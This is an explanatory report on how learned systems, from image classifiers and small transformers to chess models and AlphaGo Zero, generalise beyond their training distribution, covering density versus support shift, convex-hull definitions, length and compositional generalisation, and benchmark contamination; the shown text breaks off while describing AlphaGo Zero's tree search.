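# Generalisation beyond the training distribution: self-play, extrapolation and the limits of learned systems

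## What counts as generalising beyond the training distribution?

A learned system generalises beyond its training distribution when it performs well on inputs or tasks that its training would not have produced. Researchers ask whether this happens in image classifiers, in language models and especially in programs that learned a game by playing against themselves and now beat every human at it. Some researchers count any input unlike the stored examples as outside the distribution, while others count only inputs that training could never have produced. A fair amount of the disagreement about what neural networks can do comes from this difference in definition.

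### Learning from examples and learning by play

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters gradually until the function returns the desired outputs for a set of examples. A classifier of cat pictures, for example, takes a list of pixel values and returns the probability that the picture shows a cat. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, points out that the most common networks build this function from flat pieces joined at their edges, so that, taken literally, they are elaborate curve fitters. After training, researchers try the network on test data, which are examples they held back. A good score shows that the network has not merely stored the training examples. It does not show how the network would handle other kinds of input, because researchers commonly create the training and test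 sets by splitting one collection at random.

The training distribution gives the probability that the training process produces each possible input. Its support is the set of inputs with a probability above zero. Any training run uses only a sample from this distribution, so an input can be in the support without appearing in the training examples. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution, which may have the same support.

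A language model is a network that predicts the next word or word fragment of a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining, which produces a base model. They then train it in further stages, some using worked answers and some using reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, the learner receives a score, called a reward, instead of correct answers. The reward may come long after the actions that led to it, and training makes those actions more probable. The learner's policy is the rule, usually a network, that gives a probability to each action in a situation. The value of a position is the expected final result when play continues under a given policy. If a player following some policy would win 70 of 100 games from a certain chess position and lose the other 30, the position's value is 0.7, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0.

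Self-play is training in which a learner plays against current or earlier versions of itself. The rules of the game determine who wins, and nobody has to supply example positions because the learner's own moves produce them. The training distribution therefore changes as the learner's policy changes.

### Density shift and support shift

A distribution can shift in density or in support, with very different consequences. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a classifier that has to label points red or blue in a field divided into four squares. Suppose nine in ten training points come from the upper left square, one in ten from the lower left, and none from the right-hand squares. If the test draws equally from the two left-hand squares, this is a density shift, because only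 the frequencies have changed and every test point still lies inside the training support. If the test also draws from the right-hand squares, this is a support shift, because it includes points that had zero probability in training.

The standard statistical remedy for density shift is importance weighting, which multiplies the error on each training example by the ratio of its test probability to its training probability. In the example, points from the lower left square get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and points from the upper left a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the training support covers the test support, the weighted average error on the training distribution equals the average error on the test distribution. The right-hand squares have no training points to weight, and their ratio would require dividing by zero. Fang and colleagues prove that in this situation the weighted average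 is below the true test error for every classifier, as long as the measure of error is always positive.

They also tested the case with training points in the left two squares and test points in all four. Importance weighting did well with one arrangement of the colours and failed completely with another. The training points are compatible with any colouring of the right squares, so a classifier's behaviour there depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to produce some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) measures this ambiguity. It considers all the models of some class that fit the training support perfectly, allows test inputs up to a distance δ from the support, and records the worst performance of any of these models. This "extrapolation uncertainty"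 is zero at δ = 0 and grows with δ. A class extrapolates well if models that agree on the support also agree for some distance beyond it.

From here on, extrapolation means correct behaviour under support shift, unless a source defines it differently. The boundary is sharp in theory but much less so in practice. An input that training would produce once in a billion draws lies inside the support, yet a run of a million examples has only about one chance in a thousand of containing it. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) accordingly defines interpolation as prediction where training data are dense, and extrapolation as prediction at points far from them. It is also hard to test which kind of shift has occurred. Fang and colleagues remark that existing statistical tests detect that two distributions differ but are poor at telling whether their supports differ.

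### The convex-hull definition

A different, purely geometric definition uses the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every point. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched round them. Algebraically, it is the set of all weighted averages of the points with non-negative weights. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) say that a network interpolates when a new input falls inside the hull or on its edge, and extrapolates otherwise. They argue that, by this definition, interpolation almost never happens once the data have more than about a hundred dimensions (numbers per input).

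The theorems in their paper are older results that they cite. The most important, by Bárány and Füredi (1988), concerns points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point lands inside the hull of N earlier ones tends to one if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d and to zero if N stays below it. This threshold is about 11 trillion points for d = 100. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 dimensions, it has more than 450 digits. These figures are only a rough guide, because the theorem describes a limit and a very regular distribution, but no dataset will ever come close to the second figure.

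Balestriero and colleagues measured how often new data fall inside the hull. In simulations, they placed data on a single curved line, so that one number was enough to specify each point. The number of samples needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the line bent through. They also tested three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). The share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as they took more pixels into account. The share also fell in the internal representation of a network pretrained on ImageNet, which summarises each image in 512 numbers. When they picked ten of these numbers at random, 90% to 95% of test images lay inside the hull. With thirty, the share was 14% for the digits and no more than 1% for the photographs.

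A small calculation shows how easily this happens. Suppose there are 1,000 training samples, each with 1,000 independent continuous features, and one new sample is drawn from the same distribution. On any single feature, each of the 1,001 values is equally likely to be the largest, and equally likely to be the smallest, so the new value stays within the observed range with probability 999/1001. The probability that it does so on every feature is (999/1001)^1000, or about 13.5%. The other 86.5% of new samples fall outside the range on at least one feature, although the average new sample does so on only two of the thousand. Staying inside the convex hull of the training samples is harder still, because the hull is smaller than the box formed by these ranges. The 1,000 training points span at most 999 dimensions, so their hull has no volume in the full 1,000-dimensional space, and a new sample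 lands in it with probability zero.

Yet the new sample in this example comes from the training distribution itself, so nothing has shifted. The main difficulty with using the hull as a criterion here seems to be that it counts even the most ordinary test, a fresh draw from the same source, as extrapolation. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) reports the same difficulty for models of atoms and molecules, where the hull criterion marks most points of a high-dimensional space as out-of-distribution. The hull can also include points that lie outside the training distribution. Freeborn recounts an experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a small network to return its input unchanged, using only even numbers. It worked on nearby even numbers and gave nonsense for odd ones. Taken as a point on the number line, 7 is inside the hull because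 it lies between 6 and 8, but the training process would never have produced it.

Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that being outside the training data's convex hull is a poor indicator of how well a network generalises, and they ask for better geometric definitions. Their claim that deployed models are extrapolating is true in their sense of the word, but it is not evidence that networks cope with support shift.

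How far an input lies outside the hull may be more informative than whether it lies outside. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) found that every test image of MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the hull of the training images. This holds for CIFAR-10 even when each image is represented by the 64 numbers that a network computes just before its final decision. The most remote CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, whereas two training images are 4,838 units apart on average and the hull is 13,621 units across, so these CIFAR-10 images are only moderately far outside. Yousefzadeh distinguishes this moderate extrapolation from going entirely beyond the scope of the training set, such as using a shoe classifier to find tumours in liver scans. Only the second is a clear case of support shift.

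The most direct reply to the 2021 paper is that it counted the wrong dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, trained image classifiers whose last hidden layer, the one before the final decision, has 128 units. A second network, an autoencoder, then compressed the 128 activations into a much narrower layer and reconstructed them. If the classifier does as well with the reconstructed activations as with the originals, the narrow layer has kept the information the classifier needs. Eight numbers were enough, sometimes four, and in that compressed space nearly all test images lay inside the hull of the training images. This was not true of the raw activations. If two neurons respond to positions along a line, for example, a position between two training points is inside their hull on the line, but the pair of responses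 traces a curve as the position changes, so the responses to that position can lie off the straight segment between the two training responses.

With sixteen numbers in the narrow layer, only about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare the two criteria. Distance to the nearest training example predicted well whether the classifier would be right, but hull membership did not predict this reliably. A test image inside the hull but far from any training image was at risk of being misclassified, while one just outside the hull but close to a training image was usually classified correctly. For some measures of distance, the pattern did not hold in one group of poorly performing networks.

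The finding about distance is more useful than the finding that test images lie inside the hull in four or eight dimensions, though the distance finding comes from small networks and two image collections. Test images lie inside the hull in four or eight dimensions, and outside it in a thousand, partly because of the number of dimensions. Freeborn judges that both sides of the dispute are probably right, because a typical prediction is an extrapolation with respect to the hull but close to an interpolation along the lower-dimensional surface near which real data gather.

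### When nobody outside can see the training data

Bonnasse-Gahot could compute the distance to the nearest training image because the training images are public. No outsider can do the same for the strongest language models. As Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) point out in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, nobody can measure how far out-of-distribution a new test item is without the pretraining data. They therefore trained their own small models on arithmetic programs that they had enumerated in full, which let them measure density shift and support shift separately. Problems published after a model's training cutoff avoid exact copies but, they note, still give no measure of distance; a new programming problem may restate one from ten years ago.

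Developers disclose little that would help measure how far a test lies from the training data. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies and found that none adequately reports how far its training data overlap with the tests on which it publishes results. The European Union now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which of its many versions they had used. No provider listed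 the particular websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. Even a complete list would not be enough to measure the distance, because that requires the texts themselves.

Even with access to the training data, it is hard to tell whether a test item goes beyond it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the open training data of the language model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are training items with the same underlying logic as a test item but different wording, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They searched all of the later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining text, and found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a test drawn from programming contests. Developers'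 usual filters look mainly for shared strings of words, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

Such duplicates can also raise scores on items they don't copy. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half. At the rate of duplication they estimate for real training data, four items in 10,000, scores on held-out MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a related test stayed flat. They call this pattern shallow generalisation, and they may well be right, but Olmo 3 was already close to chance on the related test before the extra training, so that test would not have shown a modest gain.

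When a model's training data is undisclosed, a high score on a problem that looks new to a human reader is compatible with a support shift, a density shift or no meaningful shift. A failure is just as ambiguous, because the problem may have been far from anything in training, or near it and handled badly by the model. Researchers can train their own models on known data, which limits them to small models, or write tasks meant to resemble nothing on the web, as the designers of novel-task benchmarks do. They can also use games, because the rules fix which situations can arise and anyone who runs self-play can record every position it produces.

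### New positions, new opponents, new tasks

An input in a game can be new in three ways, and from here on, which of these applies matters more than whether the input lies inside the convex hull of the training data.

A new position is an arrangement that did not occur in training, though the game and the goal are the same. Chess and Go have so many possible positions that a program keeps reaching new ones in its own practice games. Most of these are new draws from the training distribution, so they involve no shift. A position that a human composes as a puzzle can involve a shift, because self-play might reach it only once in a billion games, or never.

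A new opponent plays the same game but chooses moves that the learner's own versions seldom or never chose. The resulting positions may all be legal and even simple, but the type of shift depends on how often self-play reached them. It is a density shift if the learner's earlier versions occasionally made such moves, and a support shift if they gave those moves zero probability and no other route led to the same positions.

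A new task has its own rules and goal, so the right answer can change while the input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) distinguishes covariate shift, a change in which inputs occur, from concept shift, a change in the relation between an input and its correct output. New positions and new opponents cause covariate shift, and a new task can cause concept shift as well. In the chess variant where a player wins by losing all their pieces, a position may have come up a thousand times in training on ordinary chess, but the best move may now be to give away the queen.

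## What do networks trained on fixed data do outside it?

Training data do not determine what a network does outside the region they cover, as the example of the red and blue points showed. Suppose the training data follow y = x² for x between −1 and 1. The function x² fits them, but so does a function that equals x² in this range and continues in a straight line on either side, with the slope it had at the edge. A third function that fits equals x² in this range and stays at 1 outside it. At x = 3 these functions give 9, 5 and 1. More examples from the same range would not help to choose between them, because all three would fit the new examples too. The network's output at x = 3 therefore depends on its inductive bias, and is right only if that bias happens to suit the task.

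Universal approximation theorems, which are sometimes raised as an objection, show that certain networks exist but not that training produces them. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any desired accuracy, some sufficiently large network matches the function to that accuracy throughout the region. If the region runs from −1 to 1, this implies nothing about x = 3. If it runs from −3 to 3, some network approximates x² on all of it, but other networks approximate the other two functions equally well, and training data from −1 to 1 give no reason to prefer any of them.

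A more ambitious version of the objection is that a network could approximate the way a person extrapolates, by looking at part of a curve and guessing the rest. Such a network may well exist, and training on many curves might come close to producing it. Its guesses would then have a bias that came from the kinds of curve in its training data instead of from its architecture, and they could still be wrong for a new kind of curve.

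### Straight lines beyond the data

The multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest kind of neural network, consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the sum, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With a single input x, a unit with weight w and constant b outputs zero on one side of x = −b/w and follows a sloping straight line on the other. A two-layer network adds up many of these bent lines. It can closely approximate x² between −1 and 1 by placing many bends there, but it has finitely many bends, and past the last one its output is a straight line.

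*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that gradient descent, the standard method of changing the weights in small steps that reduce the error, does not produce a network whose output keeps bending as far out as x = 1,000, although a large network could in principle do so. The paper defines extrapolation by the support of the training distribution, as this report does. Its main theorem concerns a ReLU network f and the points tv in a direction v from the origin. As t grows, the change in output over a further step h, f((t + h)v) − f(tv), approaches βh, where the slope β depends only on the direction. The difference between the network's slope and β shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, so the output becomes nearly straight soon after the data end.

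A one-dimensional example shows part of the reason. A unit that returns zero for every x below 2 contributes nothing on training inputs between −1 and 1. The training error does not depend on the unit's weights, so gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. Training therefore cannot adjust the unit to give the network's output the bend it needs at x = 2 to follow x².

For the parabola, a straight line continuing from x = 1 with slope 2 gives 1 + 2 × (3 − 1) = 5 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. At x = 10 it gives 19, where the true value is 100. A real network's slope would not be exactly 2 at the edge of the data, since some of its bends lie slightly outside the training range, but a straight line of any slope eventually falls far below the parabola.

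The proof covers two-layer networks in what theorists call the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which the network is so wide that each weight hardly moves from its starting value. It does not cover the deep networks used in practice, although the output of any ReLU network of this kind, however deep, eventually follows a straight line in every direction. The paper also shows that a ReLU network can learn a linear function everywhere if the training data are diverse enough to cover all directions. If one input never varies in the training data, for example, the network cannot learn how the output depends on it.

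This positive result helps explain when more structured networks succeed. One example is finding the shortest route from a fixed town to every other town on a road map. A classical algorithm keeps a provisional distance for each town and updates it repeatedly. The new distance to town u is the minimum, over all neighbouring towns v, of the distance to v plus the length of the road from v to u. A graph neural network (GNN) has a similar form. It keeps some numbers for each node in a graph of nodes and links, applies the same small MLP to every neighbour of a node, and combines the results. If it adds the results, the MLP must reproduce the minimum, which is not linear, and the GNN fails on road lengths or maps outside its training support. If it takes the minimum instead, the MLP only has to add two numbers, which it can extrapolate because addition is linear.

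On this account, a network extrapolates well when its designer builds the non-linear part of the task into the architecture or the inputs, leaving the network only a linear part to learn. For example, a network that received x² as an additional input would extrapolate the parabola easily. But the designer must know the right structure in advance. A GNN that takes minima has the wrong bias for a task that requires a sum.

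### Longer sequences

Current language models are transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments or other symbols) and use an operation called attention to pass information between positions. Researchers often test them on sequences longer than any in training, which is necessarily a support shift. Success on this test is called length generalisation.

Suppose a network is trained on strings of at most 20 letters, each with one letter marked, and must return the letter after the mark. The procedure "find the mark and take the next letter" works at any length. A table with a separate rule for each position of the mark fits the training data just as well but fails when the mark is at position 21. According to the theory of Zhou and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Voigt and colleagues, a transformer generalises to longer sequences only if the length-independent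 procedure needs less of the network's capacity than the position-dependent shortcut.

Zhou and colleagues made this idea more precise with RASP-L, a small programming language whose basic operations mirror those of a transformer. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes their conjecture that transformers will learn an algorithm and generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program can express the algorithm. Simplicity therefore depends on the architecture, and a task that is easy to describe in English, such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, may have no short RASP-L program. The claim is a conjecture, and Zhou and colleagues call it one, although Voigt and colleagues describe it as a proof.

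In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested length generalisation by training transformers from scratch on artificial problems. The problems use two operations on strings of letters. Replacement moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Rotation moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem asks for one or more operations in sequence, and the model writes out the string after each step before giving the answer. These intermediate steps are called a chain of thought.

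Models trained only on four-letter strings did very well on new four-letter strings but failed to produce exact answers for strings of three or five letters. They tended to add or remove letters until the length was four again. The failure on three letters suggests that difficulty was not the cause, because a shorter string is not a harder problem. Similarly, models trained only on problems with the same number of steps learned to solve those but failed when the number changed. This is a severe test, because a training set in which every string has four letters contains no evidence that length can vary. The results do not show what would happen after training on lengths from, say, 2 to 40.

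One remedy is to change how the transformer represents position. Many transformers learn a separate set of numbers for each position, so the numbers for positions beyond the longest training sequence are never trained. Zhao and colleagues cite work on arithmetic by Cho and colleagues (2024), in which transformers generalised well to longer sums when digits of the same place value, such as the tens, shared a position label. As with the GNN that takes minima, the improvement came from a designer who knew the structure of the task. The right alignment is much less obvious for computer programs. Voigt and colleagues report a finding by Cooper and colleagues that, for programs, current position encodings do not carry over to unseen lengths, and that reliable performance requires training data covering those lengths.

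### New combinations of familiar parts

A test input can also be new because it combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. Zhao and colleagues trained models on three of the four possible two-step problems in their letter world: replacement twice, replacement then rotation, and rotation then replacement. On new strings with these combinations, the models got every step and every answer right. On the missing combination, rotation twice, they got 0.01% of complete solutions right. When the training data contained only replacement twice, so that rotation itself was new, they got none right.

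On problems that required two rotations, the models always wrote the correct intermediate step but almost always gave the wrong final answer. In the training data, a replacement followed every first rotation, so the rule "after a first rotation, replace" fit all the examples. In another test, models trained on one order of the two operations were given problems in the other order. Both orders give the same result, such as CCYRN for APPLE. The models got every final answer right and every intermediate step wrong, because they wrote out the steps in the order they had learned.

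Accuracy also fell when Zhao and colleagues changed the format of the question by inserting, deleting or altering single tokens, and it fell further as the noise increased. Insertions lowered it most. Changes to the letters or to the names of the operations, some of which alter the problem itself, mattered much more than changes to the rest of the wording, as one would expect.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, and they support this partly with a theorem. It bounds the expected test loss by the training loss, plus 2BΔ, plus a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. B is the largest possible loss, and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the test inputs all lie outside the training support, Δ is 1 and the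 bound is about 2B, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed B. A bound of this kind allows for failure under support shift but does not predict it, so the case for brittleness has to rest on the experiments.

Those experiments used very uniform training data, and *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) gives reason to think this uniformity matters a great deal. Li and Webb trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small (about 90 million parameters) on an abstract pattern task. The model sees three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new tokens, and has to add a third that completes the same pattern. After "cat dog dog, sun hat", the answer is "hat". The tokens are arbitrary, so only the pattern links the two groups.

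To test whether a model represents the pattern separately from the tokens, Li and Webb averaged its activations at the third token over many ABA examples, and did the same for ABB examples. Then, in a new ABA problem, they subtracted the ABA average from the model's activations and added the ABB average. If the model then gives the correct answer for ABB, even though the input tokens are unchanged, the averages represent the abstract pattern and the model uses it. The flip rate is the share of problems in which this happens.

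More varied training data raised the flip rate in several experiments. The rate was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. With the vocabulary held at 100 tokens, it rose from 5% for two patterns to 95% for ten. It also rose from almost nothing with 200 distinct training examples to 100% with 100,000, though the models trained on few examples had failed to generalise. With small vocabularies, much longer training also produced a high flip rate, but only long after the models had begun to answer correctly by some other method.

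Li and Webb also ran a behavioural test with a support shift. They restricted some tokens during training so that each appeared only in the role of A or only in the role of B, then exchanged the roles at test time. A model that had learned which token goes with which role would fail this test. With 100 tokens, all restricted, models did well on ordinary test problems but failed the exchanged ones. With a larger vocabulary, they passed the exchanged test however many tokens were restricted. Vocabulary size clearly affected behaviour, but it is not clear that the internal mechanism explains the larger-vocabulary models' success, since the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero as the share of restricted tokens went from none to all.

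Architecture had little effect. Li and Webb removed, one at a time, features of the transformer that seem useful for abstract patterns, and the flip rate stayed between about 90% and 100%. Even an MLP without attention reached 100%, though it took roughly 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. The MLP still used the same learned numbers for a token at every position, which gave it some built-in help in recognising a repeated token.

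This is compatible with the shortest-route example, where the choice between a sum and a minimum decided the outcome, because the kind of novelty is different. In the exchanged-role test, every token and every position had appeared in training, and only the combination was new. For a network trained on numbers between −1 and 1, an input of 3 lies outside the training range altogether. It seems reasonable to expect that diverse data will help most when new inputs consist of old parts, and that architecture will matter more when some quantity leaves its training range.

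Voigt and colleagues found a similar result on a larger scale with arithmetic programs. They enumerated about 7 million programs, each a formula in one variable x with up to six operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. A model received 1,000 input–output pairs and had to write a program that reproduced all of them. Each program had a place in two spaces, one where programs with similar output curves are close together and one where programs with similar code structure are. The measure of success is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single sampled answer.

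In the density-shift experiments, each model trained on a million programs. A model trained on data spread evenly over output curves scored 30.5% on a test with the same spread, but only about 10% on two differently composed tests. A model trained on data diverse in both curves and code scored about 19% on all three, so diversity improved performance under density shift but gave a much lower score on the first test.

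To test support shift, Voigt and colleagues arranged programs by either output curve or code structure, trained models on the 80% nearest the centre, and tested them on the outer 20%. With the split by output curve, pass@1 was 13.1% both inside and outside the training support. With the split by code structure, pass@1 fell from 18.8% inside to 13.0% outside, and the share of problems solved within ten attempts fell from 41.6% to 30.5%. The models read the curves and write the code, so these transformers could handle unfamiliar curves as long as the code required was of a familiar kind. Some of the fall may have occurred because programs with unusual structure are harder for any model, and the comparison does not include a model trained on them.

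Voigt and colleagues also measured how far each test program was from its nearest neighbour in the training set. Under distribution shift, the problems models solved were on average closer to the training data than those they failed, much as Bonnasse-Gahot found for images.

### Chess positions that training never contained

Mészáros and colleagues studied a richer task, chess, and distinguished following the rules from choosing good moves. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions from games on the website Lichess. For each position, it learned to imitate the move that the chess program Stockfish judged best. The transformer did not play against itself, it does not search through possible continuations, and nothing prevents it from returning an illegal move.

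Before training, Mészáros and colleagues removed every position in which one side had more pieces of a type than it starts with, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise in real games only after a pawn has reached the far side of the board and become another piece. Because they had probability zero in training, tests on them involve a support shift. Mészáros and colleagues took some tests from the removed positions and others from puzzles with the same features. They also used the starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces under certain restrictions, and shuffled starts that ignore those restrictions. The most extreme test gave White 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights in random places, against a lone black king.

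| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top three | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles (in distribution) | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions (in distribution) | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-colour bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 43.1% |
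| Game positions with same-colour bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% | 84.6% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 13.8% |

The transformer played legal moves in almost every position. On the unusual puzzles, its only illegal moves were four attempts to move a pinned piece (one that shields its own king from attack), and it played legally in the other 338 puzzles with a pinned piece. Even with a board full of knights, nine moves in ten were legal. This is extrapolation in the strict sense, though probably the easiest kind. A knight moves the same way whether its side has two knights or fifteen, so a network that has learned how each piece moves can apply those rules to boards it has never seen.

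The quality of the moves held up less well, though the size of the drop varied a lot between tests. It was small on the unusual puzzles, where the transformer found the entire winning sequence in 54.7% of cases, against 58.8% for ordinary puzzles. Puzzles usually have one clearly best move, which makes agreement with Stockfish easier. On unusual positions from ordinary play, agreement with Stockfish's first choice fell from 56.3% to about 30%. The transformer failed almost completely on the knights-and-rooks boards.

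For starting positions, the scores of 85% and 89% for choosing one of the best ten moves are only slightly above chance. At most 20 moves are legal at the start of a game, and Mészáros and colleagues observe that neither Stockfish nor the transformer ever advanced a pawn by a single square, which leaves 12. A random choice among those 12 would be in the best ten about 83% of the time. It would match the first choice only about 8% of the time, so the first-choice score of about 23% is more meaningful.

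Mészáros and colleagues then had the transformer play full games against Stockfish at its five weakest settings. It finished third of the six players at standard chess and fifth at Chess960. On Lichess, where it played people and other programs, it earned nearly the same rating in both games (about 1,550 and 1,570). They suggest this is because human players also rely on memorised openings, which are useless in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches for moves the same way in both.

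The last test, Horde, changes the goal as well as the position. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything White has. The transformer made legal moves 96% of the time but finished last in a tournament against a version of Stockfish adapted to the variant, and its Lichess rating was about 1,180. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black, although Black is the side with the new goal. Mészáros and colleagues think the transformer had learned that captures are advantageous. Captures are usually good in ordinary chess too, so what it learned there may have suited Black's new goal better than it suited playing White with only pawns.

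### From one test to another, and from small models to large

The chess transformer's results on unusual puzzles would not have predicted its results on unusual game positions, even though both sets had the same features. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined this problem systematically for language models, using natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned (further trained) existing models on at most 128 examples from one of two standard datasets, MNLI and SNLI, and tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. The models came from the OPT and OLMo2 families and had between 2.7 and 32 billion parameters.

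Every model did well on some of the other datasets and poorly on at least one. The largest OPT model, fine-tuned on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. The ranking of models also depended on the test. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the largest OPT and OLMo2 models had similar scores on MNLI itself (89.0% and 87.4%), but OPT did much better than OLMo2 on SciTail, a dataset of science questions (74.7% against 53.7%), and much worse on PAWS (48.6% against 66.9%).

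A model that is better at the original task tends to be better at all the related ones, which could make the tests appear to agree more than they do. Boglioni and colleagues therefore recorded scores at many points during fine-tuning and calculated how far each score lay above or below what the model's performance on its own dataset would predict. For some pairs of tests, a higher score than predicted on one went with a higher score than predicted on the other, while for other pairs it went with a lower one. The same pair could show opposite patterns in two models, and larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones. The study covers one task, and Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the test data had been in the models' original training data. Still, it seems unsafe to call a model good at out-of-distribution generalisation based on a single test.

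Most of the controlled experiments used small models, but some evidence suggests that size alone does not remove the weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues saw the same failures in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. Voigt and colleagues found that each doubling of computing power added about the same number of percentage points, and that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar code structure grew slightly as models became larger. Their largest network had only eight layers, though, so extending this trend to frontier models is a considerable extrapolation.

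Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two general-purpose language models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion, on their letter problems. Both models answered at random before fine-tuning, and afterwards both failed under the same shifts as the small models. This shows that pretraining on varied text does not stop a model from learning a narrow rule when its fine-tuning data are narrow. It is much weaker evidence about how such models behave on the tasks they learned from varied text.

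Large models differ from the experimental ones above all in the variety of their training data, which mattered most in Li and Webb's experiments. Their networks inferred the pattern in a similar way to the large language models studied in earlier work, but applied it by a different internal method. Li and Webb suspect that more varied rules would be necessary to reproduce the rest of the mechanism. Voigt and colleagues point out that variety also makes the tests less novel, because it brings nearly every benchmark problem closer to something in the training data.

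In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their models on data that included a few examples of a combination the models had never seen. The models learned the combination quickly when it made up only about 1.5 in 10,000 examples. Including those examples turns a support shift into a density shift, because the combination is now rare in the training data rather than absent from it.

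## How does self-play get past the examples it was given?

Zhao and colleagues had to know which combination was missing from their training data before they could add examples of it. In self-play, the new examples come from the learner's own games.

Self-play is more than half a century old. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï et al., 2020) traces it to Arthur Samuel's checkers program, in which both sides chose moves with the same evaluation function and updated it as they played. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon later reached expert level at backgammon through self-play and surpassed an earlier program he had trained on expert data.

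### One cycle of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind presented in 2017, learned the board game Go from the rules and its own games. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a training cycle that repeats many times in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

A single network with parameters θ takes a position s and returns two outputs, (p, v) = f_θ(s). The output p gives a probability for each possible move, and v estimates the final result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. On this scale, the earlier example position, won in 70 of 100 games, has the value 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

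The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations through 1,600 short simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree. At every position s, it takes the move a for which this sum is largest:

Q(s,a) + c_puct · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

N(s,a) is the number of earlier simulations that took move a from position s, and Q(s,a) is the average value from those simulations. P(s,a) is the probability that the network gave to the move. The sum under the square root runs over all legal moves b, so it counts every earlier simulation that took a move from s. The constant c_puct sets the weight given to exploration. The second term is large for moves to which the network gave a high probability and which the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks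 as the search tries a move more often.

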